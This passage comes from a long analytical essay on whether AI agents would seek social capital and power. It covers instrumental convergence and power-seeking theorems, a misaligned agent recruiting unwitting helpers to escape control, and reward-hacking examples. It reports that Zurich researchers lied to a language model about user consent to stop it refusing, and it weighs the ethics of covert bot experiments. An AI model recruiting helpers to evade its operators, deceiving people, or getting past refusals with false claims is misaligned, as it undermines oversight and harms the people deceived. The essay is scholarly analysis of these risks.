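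Social capital can partly make up for a lack of the other five. An agent that can't break into a server may know somebody with a password, and one that can't earn money may know somebody who will lend it some. People can also do things that software can't easily do for itself, such as signing a lease or turning up at a bank with a passport. Lin argues that contacts help a person by passing on information, speaking up for them and serving as a credential, and these benefits apply to almost any project.

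But having friends also has drawbacks. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that having more options than other people can cause resentment and damage relationships, and that choosing among those options takes effort. Reciprocity also creates obligations, because if 10,000 people have done an agent favours, they may all expect something back. Contacts also attract attention, which is bad for an agent that needs to stay hidden.

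These drawbacks mean that social capital is sometimes not worth having, but the premise is only that it helps with a wide range of goals, which is hard to deny. A million dollars would also help with a wide range of goals, though most people never try very hard to get it.

### Cheap ties, and who wanted them

Scripted bots made thousands of friends on Facebook in 2011, and an agent can now talk to someone every day for a week for less than a dollar. Agents can clearly gain ties cheaply. It is much less certain that they can gain useful help at the same scale, because compliance varies widely between studies, people return fewer favours when they know they are dealing with a machine, and no one has time to keep up with hundreds of new friends. The best reason to take this premise seriously is that an agent may need only one well-placed contact, as the XZ Utils attacker did.

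All this evidence concerns what bots can get, because humans chose the goal in every socialbot experiment. Even the aNobii crawler became popular only by accident. These experiments therefore don't show that an agent would seek friends by itself.

### Why an agent might seek friends unprompted

The argument that an AI system would make friends without being told to comes from a general theory about goals. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully unless its designers took care, because certain "drives" would appear in most advanced systems. Omohundro and Bostrom both expected an intelligent system to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources.

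Bostrom called the underlying idea instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants for the sake of something else, as a person might want a car to get to work. Some instrumental goals are useful for so many purposes that we could expect agents to adopt them even without knowing what they ultimately wanted. Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent system will also be kind.

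Carlsmith applied the idea to power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He hypothesizes that agents that are intelligent and strategic enough and make the right kinds of plans will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, because it helps them achieve their objectives. Social capital is a form of power in this sense. Suppose a company tells an agent to sell cookbooks. The agent might befriend food writers to get the books reviewed, which is a subgoal of its task. It might also befriend a server administrator and a banker because they could be useful for almost anything. Only the second kind of friendship would support the premise in its worrying form.

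### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The agent follows whatever policy earns it the most reward. They then asked which way we should expect such an agent to go if we did not know its rewards.

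In a small example of the argument, an agent must choose between two doors. Behind the left door is one state, where it will stay forever. Behind the right door are three states, and it can pick one and stay there. The four states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, the best state is behind the right door. If the left door means being shut down, three-quarters of the possible reward functions give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, although none of them explicitly rewards survival.

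Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, V*(s) is the total reward from following the best policy from there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for more patient agents. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state's reward, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

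If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state from which an agent can choose among n permanent states has a power of n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. A friend who would do any of several favours gives an agent more options, and so more power by this definition.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later extended the results to agents that don't always find the best policy, which includes every real agent. The extended results apply to many ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can direct the decision-maker toward different outcomes.

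Turner and colleagues also proved that an action can lead to a more powerful state without being more likely to be the best action, which limits their result. They conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad argues that the wider argument needs this conjecture, while the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown.

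Thorstad's most effective objection changes the left door so that it leads to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If there are nine such states on the left and three states on the right, the best of the twelve is on the left 75% of the time. The theorem then suggests that most agents would choose Dreamland.

If that is right, developers can easily make agents harmless. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Either way, the theorem gives less reason to worry than it first seems to.

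The theorem also counts possible goals, but Thorstad points out that an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. Three-quarters of the reward functions in the example favour the right door, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. They train agents to be useful, which might make power-seeking rarer than the count suggests, or more common if training rewards agents for gathering resources.

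### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow argues that Bostrom moved too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it would pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take time and be likely to fail. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to acquire resources or, for the same reason, to make friends.

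To test the broader claim, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices would be rational for her. He found that Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires and towards choices that give her more options later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or protect her own survival.

The tendency towards more choices later somewhat supports the idea that agents would make friends, since a friend is largely a source of future options. However, Gallow says that having more choices is not the same as having power in any ordinary sense. A friendship can also close off options, because a person who feels betrayed may become an enemy.

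*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. Tarsney describes each position an agent could be in by the lotteries it offers, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first expands the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as more powerful than destruction, since a surviving agent could do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed.

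Real choices are rarely so simple. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. His proof can be recast as a choice between two friends. Suppose an agent faces four equally likely outcomes. A cautious friend can rule out any one, leaving the other three equally likely. An enthusiastic friend can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the agent's chance of a good outcome with each friend.

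| The agent's goals | With the cautious friend | With the enthusiastic friend |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 83% |
| One outcome is good and three are bad | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please should prefer the cautious friend, and one that is hard to please should prefer the enthusiast. We can't say which friend gives the agent more power, or which it would try to win over, without knowing something about its goals.

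Tarsney's result is more worrying for agents that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome they like. Almost every agent in the model would find absolute power attractive, and near-absolute power nearly as attractive. The theory predicts much less in a world where many parties have power and seeking more of it is risky. Social capital fits this second case because it depends on people who can say no. An agent might want friends as a step towards absolute power, but it would need more than friends to get there.

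### How much seeking the premise needs

Disagreements about power-seeking often come down to how strong a claim is at issue. Thorstad distinguishes three:

- certain things, such as money, would help many agents achieve their goals;
- many agents would pursue those things;
- many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might likewise value contacts without being willing to deceive thousands of people to get them.

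Defenders of the stronger claim reply that training can give agents the wrong goals. One agent that earned rewards for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. Similarly, an agent that learns in training that friendly people make most tasks easier might go on gathering friends when its task no longer requires them.

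Thorstad thinks such examples come from very simple systems and that language models understand human instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it answered that it would not. This is weak evidence, because a model can answer an ethical question well and still act differently during a long task. But he is right that collecting too many keys is far less extreme than overthrowing humanity.

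Premise 3 requires only that some agents seek social capital unprompted, which is weaker than Thorstad's strongest claim. A few agents that collect contacts the way the other agent collected keys would be enough. Premise 5 is harder to defend, because defending it requires explaining how a habit of making friends could become dangerous.

The field cases provide only limited evidence. The iLands agents needed income to stay active, MJ Rathbun made more enemies than friends, and humans may have been behind most of Moltbook's famous episodes. Some of these agents may have treated people as a means to a task, but none clearly made friends beyond what its instructions or surroundings encouraged.

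Researchers could get better evidence by giving an agent many tasks that do not require contacts, along with the means to make some. If the agent regularly befriended people anyway and kept up those friendships after finishing the task, that would support the premise. The support would be stronger if the behaviour persisted when researchers reworded the instructions, since a single phrase such as "be proactive" could otherwise explain it.

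### What the law makes bots disclose

An agent's gains also have to last. The most direct threat to them is disclosure, which is now a legal duty in the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply with one part of the rules, which requires machine-readable marks on the content they generate.

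Article 50 requires providers, the companies or people who develop AI systems, to design them so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines that this covers bots on social networks and AI agents that write to people while carrying out a task. People must learn this no later than the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The system must also disclose what it is when somebody asks.

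Agents also have to disclose whom they act for, which could limit an operator more than the label "AI" does. If fifty friendly accounts all name the same company, their contacts can see that they are dealing with one company rather than fifty separate acquaintances. Disclosure would also make mutual friends seem less independent, and mutual friends reassure people partly because they seem to have approved the account separately.

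Under the guidelines, one clear notice should usually be enough, but they call for reminders where people may become emotionally attached, as with AI companions. An exception applies when it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but the Commission reads this as covering only cases where almost no doubt remains.

Several of the cases in earlier sections would still escape:

- The aNobii crawler was a simple program that collected data and never answered anyone. The duty covers only AI systems that can take part in an exchange.
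- Workers in scam compounds who use ChatGPT to help write their messages might not have to disclose it. The duty does not apply when a person reviews the AI's text and sends it as the main party to the conversation.
- An operator who builds a bot in order to deceive people would be its provider, so the law would rely on the deceiver to disclose the deception.

Even an operator whose bot discloses that it is an AI could break the law if the bot manipulates people harmfully. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the legislation, lists harmful manipulation and deception by AI among the practices that have been illegal since February 2025.

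California's 2018 law is older and much narrower. It bans using a bot that pretends to be human in order to sell something or influence a vote. It would not stop a bot from posing as a person merely to make friends or ask them for introductions.

The state legislature considered closing this gap with a bill that would have required every bot to disclose what it was before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410*, 2025). A committee kept the bill from advancing in August 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025).

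California has since passed narrower laws. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the governor had signed several bills on chatbots by mid-September 2026. *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (Focal News, 2026) reports that large businesses will have to disclose their AI chatbots from 2027, so customers will know when they are talking to a company's software. That requirement will not cover an anonymous operator with 300 fake profiles, because such an operator is not a large business.

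The Assembly committee accepted that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots. It hoped that labels on other bots would still teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. But if most bots are labeled, people may assume that an unlabeled account belongs to a human, which would make a hidden bot more convincing.

### Checking who is behind an account

Verification could help where labels rely too much on honesty. The Commission suggests that an agent could carry an electronic credential in a digital identity wallet, an official app for storing proofs of identity. The credential could show who the agent acts for and what it is allowed to do. Someone emailed by an agent claiming to represent a university could then check the claim.

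Agent credentials work well against an agent that lies about whom it represents, but not against one that claims to be a person, because that agent wouldn't present a credential. To catch it, a platform would have to ask people to prove they are human. Many honest users would dislike this, including those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and people hiding from violent partners.

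Even then, an identity check only confirms who someone is at the time of the check. Scammers already buy other people's identity documents, and the agent at Fedora used a volunteer's old account, which a check at registration would not have revealed. "Jia Tan" might have passed any test for being human, because a human seems to have run the persona. The people running XZ Utils needed to know whether their new maintainer was trustworthy, which is harder to verify.

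### What survives exposure

Trust in a false persona may collapse when people learn the truth. The Assembly committee says that users often feel deceived when they learn that a bot has replaced a real person. Its example is Liv, a Facebook character that Meta presented as a Black queer mother of two. Critics accused the company of "digital blackface". The WhatsApp participant who could not believe that a new friend "wasn't real" lost that friendship.

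This makes an agent's social capital more fragile than a person's usually is. If a man turns out to have lied about his job, his friends may still value the years they spent with him, whereas a bot's friends may conclude that there was never anybody to be friends with. But some people become attached to companions that they know are AI, so some friends could learn the truth and stay. It is uncertain how many would stay after months of deception.

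One operator's personas can also be exposed together. Suppose each has a 5% chance of exposure every month. If ten personas have no visible connection, each has a 54% chance of lasting a year, so five or six should survive. If exposing any one would reveal the rest, the chance that they all survive the year is about 0.2%. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the personas unconnected, but then they can't vouch for one another, which is one of the main advantages of having several.

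Exposing an agent does little to undo gains that no longer depend on trust, such as copied phone numbers, completed payments and hidden backdoors. So premise 4 holds better for agents that quickly turn friendships into such gains than for agents that need people to stay loyal.

The people who run the agent can also correct it. A developer can retrain it, and an operator can switch it off or take over its accounts. For social capital to protect the agent, people it has befriended would have to oppose this. This could happen, since even the aNobii crawler had defenders. But they could not stop administrators from suspending it. Defenders would protect an agent better if they included the people with the power to switch it off.

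### Three ways it could become dangerous

Whether social capital could amount to dangerous power depends on who is using it and for what. There are three main possibilities:

| Threat | Who sets the goal | Does it need an agent that seeks friends unprompted? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator uses bots for human ends | The operator | No | Data collected on Facebook, romance-baiting, the XZ attack |
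| A misaligned agent recruits helpers | The agent | Yes | A few agents that asked people for money or attacked a critic |
| People gradually come to depend on agents | Nobody | No | Attachment to companion apps |

The evidence is by far the strongest for the threat from operators. Criminals already use language models to befriend people for money. Much of this is ordinary crime made cheaper, which is the usual objection. But the XZ attack, which relied mainly on two years of helpful work, threatened far more than individual victims' savings.

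AI agents could reduce the human effort needed to spend years earning a software project's trust. Suppose a person can make only one attempt to become a trusted maintainer, with a 1% chance of success. An operator whose agents make 100 independent attempts with the same odds has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attempts would not be fully independent, because maintainers warn other projects after an attack. The calculation also assumes that agents can do useful work for years without arousing suspicion.

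A misaligned agent would have a harder time. It might want to keep running after its operator decides to stop it, and need one person to rent a server and another to pass an identity check. It could ask each person for a small favour that looks innocent on its own, so that no helper would understand the whole plan. Bostrom's idea that an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control could work this way, and the agent would not need thousands of friends.

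But unlike the operator, who needs only one of 100 attempts to succeed, such an agent may need every helper to keep quiet. If it had 20 helpers and each had a 5% chance of mentioning something odd to the wrong person, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The agent would do better with one or two very well-placed friends, but such people have the most reason to be careful. This threat also depends on the weakest premise, that agents would seek such friends at all. The evidence for the threat is slight, but it deserves attention because the harm could be very large.

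The third threat is a gradual loss of human influence that requires no plot and perhaps no deception. In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. If AI takes over more of that work, people could lose influence over those institutions. They could lose social capital in a similar way. A man who lets an agent answer his messages, suggest whom to meet and remember his friends' birthdays may find after some years that the agent keeps up most of his relationships.

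Tarsney gives an example that helps explain why this is hard to notice. A group of friends is ordering pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept anyone's choice of toppings. In Tarsney's sense, each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. People who defer to an agent about whom to meet are in a similar position as long as they could overrule it. They lose power only when they no longer know enough people, or know them well enough, to manage without the agent.

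Disclosure would do little to prevent this, because everyone would already know that the agent was an AI. The experiments with bots can't show whether it is happening, because the longest lasted months and the change might take a decade. Lin's position generator, which asks people whom they know in each job on a list, would be a better instrument. An early sign would be that people who rely heavily on agents could name fewer contacts each year, while similar people who don't rely on agents could name as many as before.

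## May researchers deceive people to measure this?

Researchers can survey people about whom they know without deceiving them. But most of the bot experiments depended on people not knowing they were taking part. The Facebook users who accepted friend requests from bots in 2011 thought they were adding a person, and those who argued with the University of Zurich's accounts on r/ChangeMyView took them for other members.

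Both research teams defended the deception in much the same way. Their argument has four premises:

1. The threat is real, because people with worse intentions could do the same thing.
2. Only people who are unaware of an experiment show how they would behave in real life.
3. The risk to each person is minimal.
4. The knowledge protects many others.

Boshmaf and colleagues argued that realistic experiments with minimal risk were the only reliable way to estimate whether an attack like theirs would work. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) quoted a message in which the Zurich researchers called their study crucial, "even if it meant disobeying the rules" against undisclosed AI. ZME Science's *University of Zurich researchers secretly deployed AI bots on Reddit* includes a later comment in which the researchers added that malicious actors could already use the same capabilities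 to manipulate elections, for example.

### Unaware of what?

The first premise is much easier to defend now than in 2011, since criminals now use language models to befriend their victims. But people learn less from another demonstration of a threat they already understand well. When Boshmaf's team began, it was unclear whether a large group of coordinated bots could last eight weeks on Facebook. A team repeating the experiment today would need a more specific question.

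One such question is how large the effects are outside a study. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, quotes the Zurich researchers' complaint that earlier work on AI persuasion took place in "highly artificial environments", often with paid participants. They argued that people who have consented can't show how they would react if they didn't know anyone was trying to persuade them. Tadepalli gives another reason to want evidence from ordinary life, which is that persuasion is one of the few hard-to-grade tasks where researchers can check whether an AI's results carry over to the real world.

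However, people can know that they are in a study without knowing what it tests. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited people to use a chatbot for eight weeks and hid from them that it was arguing against their views. The volunteers in the WhatsApp study of romance-baiting knew they were in a study, but not that one of their partners was an AI. The fundraising experiment, also described in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured donations of real money from people who had agreed to take part.

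Whether the second premise is true depends on the research question. Researchers measuring how many people accept a stranger's friend request need people who don't know about the study, because anyone who has signed up expects to hear from strangers. They can often use volunteers to study what happens once a conversation has started. The Zurich experiment is a harder case because, although it studied conversations, the people in them had come to the forum for their own reasons and posted opinions they actually held.

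### Small risks and large numbers

Both teams took some steps to limit harm. Boshmaf and colleagues got approval from their university's ethics board, encrypted and anonymised the data, and deleted it after their analysis. They also created the 102 accounts by hand to avoid giving business to a company that breaks CAPTCHAs. The Zurich researchers said their accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day, a negligible number on a forum that gets about 7,000.

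That is about 0.2% of the forum's comments, but the percentage doesn't measure the effect on someone who received one, such as a person who shared their views on sexual assault and got a reply from an invented survivor. The university told the moderators that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed. In a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, she wrote that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not "low risk".

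Considering only the risk to each person can also hide how serious a risk is overall. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would steal the Facebook data before the researchers deleted it. Each person's risk would be small, but a single theft would expose hundreds of thousands of people at once.

The Facebook case gives some support to the fourth premise, that the knowledge protects many people. Boshmaf later developed Íntegro, the system that helped a Spanish social network find fake accounts, though it is hard to say how much the 2011 experiment contributed.

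The Zurich experiment deceived people for less scientific benefit. Secrecy made the setting realistic, but the lack of random assignment left the comparison between humans and AI weak. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the project's scientific quality "more than dubious" and added that "bad science is bad ethics" (Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

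The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic (*The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen*, 2025) that the covert study's general finding agreed with laboratory experiments. This suggests that people could have learned much the same thing without a covert study. Still, nobody could be sure that laboratory results would hold on a real forum until somebody checked. A second covert experiment would be harder to justify now that one has been done.

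When researchers weigh the benefits of a deceptive study, they also have to subtract the knowledge others would be unable to gain if it caused a scandal. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research warns in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that companies use ethics failures as a reason to restrict research on their platforms. The coalition also thinks companies are probably running many more unethical AI experiments, with even less oversight than scientists have. If so, stricter rules for universities alone would leave the public exposed to most of these experiments and unable to read the results.

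### Consent, intimacy and good will

The most basic objection is that nobody agreed to take part. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified when research has high social value, but that informed consent underpins respect for people and supports their autonomy.

*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016) explains why deception conflicts with autonomy. Researchers deceive people because they expect them to behave differently if they know the truth. But the more that knowing about the bots would change people's behavior, the more reason they have to want to know, and the stronger the objection to deceiving them. Researchers disagree about whether this objection is decisive. In a survey the paper cites, 22% of researchers who study online communities and related subjects said that informed consent is always necessary.

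Some deceptions also create a false intimacy. Krafft and colleagues note that even a bot that upvotes random posts is slightly deceptive, because it has no preferences. At the other extreme, they think it would be intuitively unethical for a bot to tell a person that it loved them. A Facebook bot that posts random quotations is near the harmless end of this range. The Zurich accounts went much further. One described being abused at 15, and another claimed to be a trauma counsellor. A reader might respond to such a story with a painful memory of their own, and later learn that they had confided in software.

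People may also object that researchers used their good will against them. Regan did something similar with his bottles of Coke, but his participants had volunteered for a study and lost at most the price of a few raffle tickets. Members of r/ChangeMyView had agreed only to give strangers a fair hearing. Researchers who count how often members reward a stranger's argument are treating that fairness as a weakness. If members conclude that they were foolish to listen, they will be less willing to hear out the next sincere stranger.

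Economists generally forbid deception in experiments for a related reason. According to Krafft and colleagues, economists mainly worry that people who expect tricks will behave differently in later studies, including honest ones. The same worry applies to a forum, where the harm to members goes beyond worse data.

### Confidence that members are human

Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, had given up most social media because he found it toxic. He told Ho that r/ChangeMyView had been "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas" and that the experiment left him feeling violated. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

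An experiment by Harrell and Traeger supports this concern. They found that people in a network were less generous when they knew bots were present, so suspicion of bots can make people treat one another worse. The moderators also argued that such experiments affect whole communities as well as individuals.

The Zurich accounts were few, so unless there were many other bots on the forum, members who assumed they were talking to a human were nearly always right. The possibility that other people were running bots doesn't by itself show that members' confidence was misplaced, and the announcement gave them less reason to be confident.

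The announcement also reached far more people than the bots, which replied to about a thousand posts on a forum with 3.8 million members. Debriefing, which means telling people afterwards what researchers did and why, therefore spread much of the harm to the community's trust. Secrecy would have been worse, because nobody could have objected. Researchers who plan to debrief people should count this loss of trust among the experiment's harms before they begin.

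### People who accepted nothing

The friends of the Facebook bots had 1,085,785 other friends, none of whom had accepted a bot's request. Even so, the bots gained access to the birth dates of about 535,000 of these people and the home cities of about 174,000.

Many of these people had presumably let friends of friends see their details. They had accepted some risk by doing so, but were relying on their friends to add people they knew. Elovici, Fire and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Considerations when Employing Fake Identities in OSN for Research*, call this kind of harm indirect exposure. (An OSN is an online social network.) Their taxonomy covers three groups that an experiment with fake profiles can harm:

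| Who | Possible harms |
|---|---|
| Users | Taking part without consent; exposure through a friend; publicity for weaknesses that attackers can exploit; wasted time |
| The platform's operator | Broken terms of service; publicity for security flaws before it can fix them; wasted computing resources; distorted statistics; disclosure of commercial secrets |
| Advertisers and investors | Misleading figures about the size and value of the audience |

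Some of these harms are trivial in a small experiment. Facebook had about 83 million fake profiles in August 2012, so 102 more would hardly have misled an investor. Others are easier to overlook. If a researcher's bot befriends a criminal's bot without the researcher realizing it, the criminal becomes a friend of a friend to everyone who is friends with the researcher's bot. The fake profiles can also distort the results of another research team that mistakes them for real people.

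Elovici and colleagues wrote mainly about collecting data, so their taxonomy leaves out the people a bot pretends to resemble. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research includes them, arguing that the Zurich experiment misrepresented marginalised groups. For instance, one account posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A reader who believed it might have formed a mistaken idea of what Black people think.

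Elovici and colleagues also ask whether researchers could learn the same thing with less intrusion. Some of them had worked on the experiments in which bots befriended employees of particular companies. They compare active profiles, which send friend requests, with passive ones, which only read what any logged-in user can see. The researchers found more employees and more links between them with active profiles, but both methods gave similar results for identifying the companies' leaders. Researchers who only wanted to identify leaders therefore didn't need to deceive employees into becoming friends.

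For studies that need deception, Elovici and colleagues recommend telling people afterwards and perhaps offering token compensation. They admit this is less ethical than getting consent first, but telling people afterwards lets them report any harm and may teach them to be more careful about whom they accept.

### Bots as confederates

Psychologists deceived people in experiments long before there were bots. Some used confederates, who work for the researcher while posing as participants or bystanders. Solomon Asch had confederates give wrong answers to see whether people would conform. Stanley Milgram had them stand on a pavement and look up at a tall building, and passers-by looked up too.

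Krafft and colleagues argue that bots can do this job better in some respects. A researcher can assign a bot's gender or personality at random, publish its code so that others can repeat the experiment, and run it among thousands of people for months. The researcher might vary a single action, a feature of the profile or the bot's overall behaviour, or might fill a forum thread with bots that talk to one another, so that a newcomer enters an invented social situation.

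Because consent is often impractical in such experiments, Krafft and colleagues propose three guidelines to keep the risk minimal:

- Bots should behave like ordinary users, and only on sites where bots are already present.
- Researchers should take steps to prevent direct harm, for instance by filtering offensive content and avoiding explicit deception.
- They should carefully weigh the costs and benefits for the particular site, and use a design with consent if they can.

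The Facebook experiment does badly on the first guideline. Krafft and colleagues name Facebook as a site where a bot may be unusual. Its users tended to befriend people they already knew, which made Facebook a demanding test for the bots but also made the bots' requests a departure from ordinary life. The Zurich experiment does no better, because the forum banned undisclosed AI and the accounts invented personal histories.

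As bots spread, the first guideline also allows researchers to release more of them, because encountering one becomes part of everyday life. Oddly, a site that has failed to protect its users from manipulation would then be a more acceptable place to experiment on them. Krafft and colleagues consider a stricter version, which would allow bots only where people are aware of them. That would protect users better, but researchers would learn less about how people behave when they don't expect bots.

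They also acknowledge that their guidelines are probably enough to satisfy an ethics board but do not meet the strictest demands of the Belmont Report, the main statement of ethical principles for research on people in the United States. In practice, boards often accept small violations of autonomy if the expected benefits are large enough.

### When researchers may skip consent

In the United States, a federal regulation known as the Common Rule sets out when an ethics board may waive informed consent. California State University San Marcos' *Waiver Regulations* gives an older version with four conditions, and the revised text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) adds one about identifiable information. Together they require that:

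1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably use that information in a form that doesn't identify people;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
5. people receive relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Boshmaf and colleagues worked at the University of British Columbia, in Canada, so the Common Rule is only a point of comparison for their experiment. The friend requests meet its standards fairly well, because an unwanted request from a fake account was an ordinary nuisance by 2011, and researchers could not have asked people for permission without changing how they responded.

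The data collection is much harder to justify. The published results give the percentage of people whose details were visible, and a program can calculate that by recording only whether it can see a birth date, without storing the date itself. The bots also collected news feeds and messages on people's walls, which the researchers left out of the analysis. The experiment would therefore probably fail the condition on identifiable information, although that condition did not exist at the time.

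The waiver probably also affected people's rights, since so many bystanders had their details exposed. The paper's ethics section describes the approval and the handling of data but does not mention debriefing people afterwards. The team could have messaged the 3,055 people who had accepted a bot. Messaging more than a million bystanders would have been a nuisance to them, which is another reason not to collect their data. A board could reasonably have approved the requests and refused the rest of the study.

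The usual practice in Switzerland is similar but has more requirements. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says that before letting researchers skip consent, she would look for a risk no greater than in daily life, a question that no other method can answer, and knowledge valuable enough to justify the waiver. Researchers must also debrief people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

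Hurst adds that research in a community needs the consent of whoever has authority there, just as a study in a school needs the school's agreement. On Reddit, that means the moderators. It is less clear whom Boshmaf's team should have asked. Facebook could have given permission to use its site, but a company that sells advertising represents its users poorly, and it would have had an interest in how well its defences performed.

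By Hurst's standards, the Zurich experiment needed the moderators' permission, which the researchers never sought. She also thinks the invented trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen that persona if she had been on the committee.

### What followed the Zurich experiment

The university's ethics committee reviewed the experiment in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules.

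This advice was not binding, and The Atlantic reports that the committee could not reject a study. The researchers later told the moderators that the university's review board had approved their study, and gave an approval number. This approval was evidently weaker than it sounded, because the committee had advised against the secrecy and rule-breaking that the researchers considered necessary.

The CMV Mod Team says that the committee authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers later switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers personalised the arguments by having a language model guess personal details from people's posting histories.

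The researchers falsely told that model that the users had consented to take part and to share their data, and added that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the text. The researchers presumably included the false claim so that the model would not refuse. A model usually can't check such a claim, so anyone willing to lie can get around this kind of safeguard. In this case, a refusal might have protected people who didn't know anyone was profiling them.

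Reddit caught 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts within two weeks and hid their posts. The other 13 carried on, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments over about four months. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why, if Reddit could detect the accounts during the study, it didn't ban them until the moderators complained.

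The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to oppose publication, apologise, review how the study gained approval, and require moderators' permission for such research in future. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with communities beforehand. But it said that it could not block publication and that suppressing such important insights would be disproportionate.

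On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. By the end of the month the researchers had decided not to publish. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

The researchers had a better case than this reaction suggests. They studied a forum where people ask others to challenge their views, they read every comment before posting it, and they revealed the experiment themselves. Even MacGregor thought they meant well and were right that the problem was serious.

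The researchers checked the comments and said that none advocated harmful positions, but The Atlantic found that the accounts had argued that a conspiracy theory about the 11 September 2001 attacks had some merit. The invented story of childhood abuse also passed the review. The researchers seem to have looked for harmful opinions and paid too little attention to the harm of false testimony.

The researchers also can't argue that the moderators were hostile to research, since one moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderation team was happy to help researchers, especially those who explained their plans in advance. The moderators would have refused this study, and the researchers could have guessed that from the forum's rules. But a community's right to refuse means little if researchers ask permission only when they expect to get it.

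The researchers later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible. The university began an internal investigation but has apparently not published the outcome.

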